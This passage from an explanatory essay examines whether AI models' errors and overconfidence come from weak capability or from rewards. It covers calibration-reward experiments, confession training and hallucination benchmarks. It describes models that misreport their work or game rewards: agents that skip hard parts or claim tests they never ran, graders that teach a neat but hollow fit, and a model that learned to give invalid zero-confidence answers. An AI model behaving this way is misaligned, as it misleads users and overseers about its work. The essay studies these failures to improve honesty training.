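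The difference between two kinds of pairs suggests that the errors are not just noise. Fable 5 got 69% right on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are among the 92, it got only about four right of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would almost always do better. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on such pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, even though a proposal that answers it well can still be a poor use of six months.

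None of this shows a model overselling its work. A model choosing between two proposals has no opportunity to make its own work look good, so a wrong choice is a shortfall in capability. But developers also use models as graders. Training with a grader that made random mistakes would still slowly improve proposals. A grader that consistently gave higher scores to proposals that neatly fit the question would train models to produce that neat fit, even if the proposals were no better. Thin capability in the grader can therefore teach the model it grades to look good. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark from 1,099 real research proposals, warn that without a reliable first filter, research agents risk multiplying flawed methods.

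### Whether gains on checkable work carry over

In the TASTE results, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although they were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Whatever they had learned from training on long tasks that can be marked did not visibly help. This is discouraging because the lack of training in hard-to-check fields would matter less if practice on mathematics and code improved judgment in general.

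Evidence from inside the laboratories is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but The Rundown AI cautions that those gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If these recollections are accurate, agents became more useful at a hard-to-check part of the job between the two models.

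Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, have risen steeply, which is also evidence against gains being strictly limited to checkable work. But laboratories may have trained models directly on that kind of work, with people or models as graders, so the rise may not have come from training on mathematics and code.

Scientists' own use of AI fits an explanation based on difficulty. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. That comparison keeps the kind of task constant and varies the difficulty, which is more than most of this evidence does. However, a request that needs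 more expertise is also harder to check, and a scientist who misses a mistake does not send a follow-up at all. (Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI, and the third is a paid contractor there.)

Failures seem to follow difficulty and lack of practice at least as closely as they follow checkability. The serving code is the clearest example, because it is checkable and the agents usually failed at it. Most of these studies measured how often models succeeded, not how they described their failures, so it is still uncertain how much the reward contributes where checking is hard.

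### A cleaner experiment

To separate the causes, researchers would need to vary the grader and keep everything else the same. They could use tasks that can be checked completely, but only with a lot of work, such as programs with a large hidden set of tests, or analyses of data in which they had planted the true answer. They would pair tasks that the starting model solves equally often, then randomly assign one of each pair to a strong grader, which runs the complete check, and the other to a weak grader, which takes a quick look. Separate copies of the model would train on the two sets with the same number of attempts and computing budget, so that neither got more practice.

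Both copies would next do the same new tasks. Experts who did not know which copy had produced the work would check it completely, while other reviewers, with only as much time as a busy colleague has, decided whether to accept it. These invented results, per 100 tasks, show how to read the outcome:

| What the weak grader did | Right, strong → weak | Wrong but accepted, strong → weak | Share of wrong work accepted |
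|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 → 60 | 16 → 16 | 40% → 40% |
| Taught the model less | 60 → 50 | 16 → 20 | 40% → 40% |
| Taught it to look successful | 60 → 60 | 16 → 28 | 40% → 70% |

Users would face more hidden failures in both of the last two rows, but the model's bad work has become more convincing only in the last one. The experts should also compare each final report with the record of the run, because an agent that reports a test it never ran has oversold its work, whether or not a reviewer believes it. Repeating the experiment with easier and harder tasks would show whether the weak grader does more damage on tasks the model already struggles with, as the earlier arithmetic on RLHF suggests.

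Wen's programming experiment had much of this design, with a reward based on two easy tests and a control that rewarded true correctness. A version for agents would take more work. Researchers would need about 170 wrong results from each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of wrong results that reviewers accept. If 40% of all results are wrong, they would have to fully check about 425 tasks per group. They would also need several training runs with each grader, since two runs with the same grader can turn out differently. The experiment can cover only work that somebody can eventually check, so its results would be least certain for research strategy and long-range judgment, where Greenblatt expects the trouble to last longest.

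## What changes when the reward is changed and the model is not

The effect of changing only the reward is much easier to test on short questions than on agents' work, because a program can check every answer. If a better reward makes a model less overconfident but the model still gets just as many answers wrong, then the reward can fix the overconfidence, and the errors come from a lack of ability.

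### A reward that pays for honest doubt

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Ordinary RLVR pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignores q. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and any answer with zero confidence earns 0.

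If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The model's choice of q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model still gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and −0.40 if it claims certainty. For an answer with an 80% chance, the figures are 0.64 and 0.60, so overclaiming reduces the reward much less when the answer is likely to be right.

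Some penalties for miscalibration remove the incentive to be right. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and useless. Under the squared penalty, this answer gets a reward of 0, always less than the p² that an honest attempt gets on average. Under a logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, an honest attempt averages less than 0 if its chance of being right is below about 65%, so the deliberately wrong answer gets the higher reward.

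Damani and colleagues tried both penalties on a toy task, in which a model had to guess which of five options would come up next. Under the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its calibration error was 0.00 and its accuracy was 0%. Under the squared penalty it got 34.4% right, with a calibration error of 0.02. (On real questions the logarithmic version did not collapse, though it did slightly worse.)

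### The errors stay and the certainty goes

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. One copy was trained with ordinary RLVR and another with the calibration reward, both on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed.

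One test question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018; the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLVR copy answered Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence. The other copy answered David W. Schiedek, with 25% confidence, and added that he was not a well-known figure in the field. The second answer was no more correct than the first, but its stated doubt would have given a reader good reason to look it up.

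*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training. In this table, "familiar" tasks resemble the training questions and "unfamiliar" ones come from other fields or datasets. Each cell gives the result under RLVR, then under the calibration reward.

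| Study and tasks | Wrong answers per 100 | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, familiar | 37 → 38 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, unfamiliar | 46 → 44 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues, familiar | 36 → 35 | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues, unfamiliar | 56 → 56 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

The calibration reward cut calibration error by 40% to 92% but barely changed the number of wrong answers. This is the clearest evidence so far that the two causes can be separated, at least in small models answering short questions.

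In the first study, the copy trained for calibration had a different reward and also wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR copy for the same kind of analysis, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the calibration-trained copy to skip the analysis, its error was still only 0.09. Most of the difference in error therefore came from the reward.

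The RLVR copy also seems to have had information about which of its answers were right that its stated confidence did not reflect. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while its token probabilities for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72. Under the calibration reward, stated confidence reached 0.69. The model's stated confidence therefore became nearly as informative as the RLVR copy's token probabilities already were, as the incentive explanation predicts.

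RLVR's reward ignored confidence, and it mostly left the model's existing poor calibration in place rather than teaching it to bluff. The base model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.53 before any reward training, and RLVR lowered it to 0.37 by making the model more accurate. On unfamiliar tasks RLVR increased the error, but only from 0.40 to 0.46. The experiment is strong evidence about what a better reward can fix, but much weaker evidence about what caused the poor calibration.

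### Paying for the admission separately

An agent reporting on a day's work could lose reward by admitting that it had skipped something. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a form of training that removes this penalty. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. An agent that skipped the hard part can therefore keep any reward for its work and get more for admitting what it skipped.

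The trained models had low false negative rates: their confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. This is encouraging, because a model that can describe its fault in a confession evidently had enough information to report it. But a model that confessed to everything would also have a low false negative rate, so the rate of false confessions matters just as much. The main answer can also be dishonest even when the confession is honest, so someone who reads only the summary at the top doesn't benefit unless the product shows them the confession too.

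Related work suggests that training a model to admit one kind of fault can lead it to admit others. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. *Split Personality Training* raises the objection that such methods adjust the same network that does the ordinary work, so they could make it worse at that work. Its method trains an honest reporter as an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

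### More knowledge without more restraint

The reverse comparison is between models that differ in ability but all show poor restraint. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis' test of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong, so a model that guesses does so despite having permission to abstain.

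Besides accuracy, the test reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the hallucination rate mentioned earlier. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong, partly right and declined ones. A model that answered 98 of 100 questions correctly and the other two wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 2% of its answers were false.

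In April 2026, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% and had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The 86% applies only to the 43 questions in 100 that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 0.65 for every right one. The net score of 20 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* confirms this, since 57 minus 37 is 20. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* mistakenly divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gives 1.51 false answers for every right one.

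The same arithmetic, run backwards from the published rates and net scores, gives approximate counts for two rivals:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers per hundred questions than Opus 4.7, and about 17 more wrong ones. It is better for someone who loses little from a wrong answer, such as a person who checks every answer anyway. Opus 4.7 is better when a wrong answer does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

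Models from different companies differ in far more than restraint, so comparing successive models from one company is fairer, though still not controlled. GPT-5.5's net score was 14 points above its predecessor's, mostly because it knew more. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it also tried to answer 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%. That works out to nearly two more right answers and nearly two more wrong ones per hundred questions, so Anthropic's net score did not change even though its new model knew more.

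OpenAI's next big release went the other way. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Sol got 60 questions in 100 right and Astra 64, Sol would have given about 37 wrong answers and Astra about 18. With Sol's hallucination rate, Astra would still have given about 33. Most of the improvement therefore came from Astra declining to answer more often when it didn't know, although a change of reward is only one possible reason for that.

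OpenAI's own hallucination rates for Astra are far lower than 51%. Its launch post gave 4.2% and later 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). A buyer will learn very little from comparing hallucination rates without checking which questions each one covers and what its denominator is.

The December 2026 standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are not comparable with April's, because the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, more than half of the 21 it does not get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next at 8%.

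A model evidently does not need much knowledge to refrain from guessing, though accuracy does seem to depend on knowledge, since Artificial Analysis (2026) has generally found that larger open models get more of these questions right. But a low hallucination rate does not prove that a model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Its net score would be 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

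### How far the new habit carries

Rewarding honesty does not end overconfidence everywhere. In both controlled studies, the calibration error was much higher on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. If the model could already judge its own accuracy and overstated its confidence only because training rewarded it, a reward for honesty should end the overconfidence on both kinds of task.

Some failures also don't show up in the averages. On CommonsenseQA, both of the copies that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA got about 91% right, but the calibration error was 0.09 for the RLVR copy and 0.30 for the copy trained with the calibration reward. The RLVR copy's confidence was near 100% on every answer, which was almost correct on such an easy test, while the other copy's confidence was too low. On SimpleQA, where both got about 12% right, the calibration reward reduced the error from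 0.88 to 0.34, but confidence was still far too high.

If the copy was consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident on each test, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA. That is a difference of only 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79. The copy seems to have partly learned the middling confidence that suited its training questions, of which it got about 44% right. But it also learned to doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones, at least on CommonsenseQA, where its AUROC was 0.73, against 0.50 for the RLVR copy.

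Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak transfer. They sampled answers from three models before any calibration training and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. They also prove that the less likely a model is to state a confidence value, the less reinforcement learning pushes it towards that value. If a model almost never says "30%", training has few chances to reward it for doing so. The same limit stopped Qu's models from learning to combine operations they had never combined.

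Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers set a target confidence for each answer. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The researchers balance the examples so that every level of confidence appears equally often. The model is trained to imitate the reasoning only from its right answers, but to match the confidence targets for all its answers.

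CalibSFT on its own starts from the same model but changes the training examples, not the reward. It cut calibration error from 34.36 to 14.23 percentage points on mathematics and from 46.94 to 25.49 on unfamiliar tasks, while accuracy moved by about a point on both. The model also became better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on mathematics, but worse at it on unfamiliar tasks, where AUROC (out of 100) fell from 65.71 to 61.20.

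That combination suggests the model lowered its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on unfamiliar tasks fell from about 92% to about 72%, while its accuracy stayed near 46%. Its confidence also became a slightly worse guide to which answers a user should check. Adding the calibration reward after CalibSFT reduced the error on unfamiliar tasks to 18.20 and raised AUROC to 71.31, both better than with either method alone.

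So part of what looks like bluffing is itself a lack of capability. To state its confidence accurately, a model has to estimate how likely it is to be right, and it seems to learn this partly field by field. Changing the reward can remove most of the overconfidence on familiar questions. Unfamiliar questions are a better guide to what a customer will ask over several months, and on those, changing the reward alone removed 54% of the overconfidence in one study and 40% in the other. Both studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at applying the skill to unfamiliar questions.

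Damani and colleagues expect that more varied training data would improve transfer. That is plausible, but developers can add variety only where they can mark the answers, because the formula needs a value for c. They cannot compute this reward for tasks where nobody can tell whether the work is right, such as choosing a research project.
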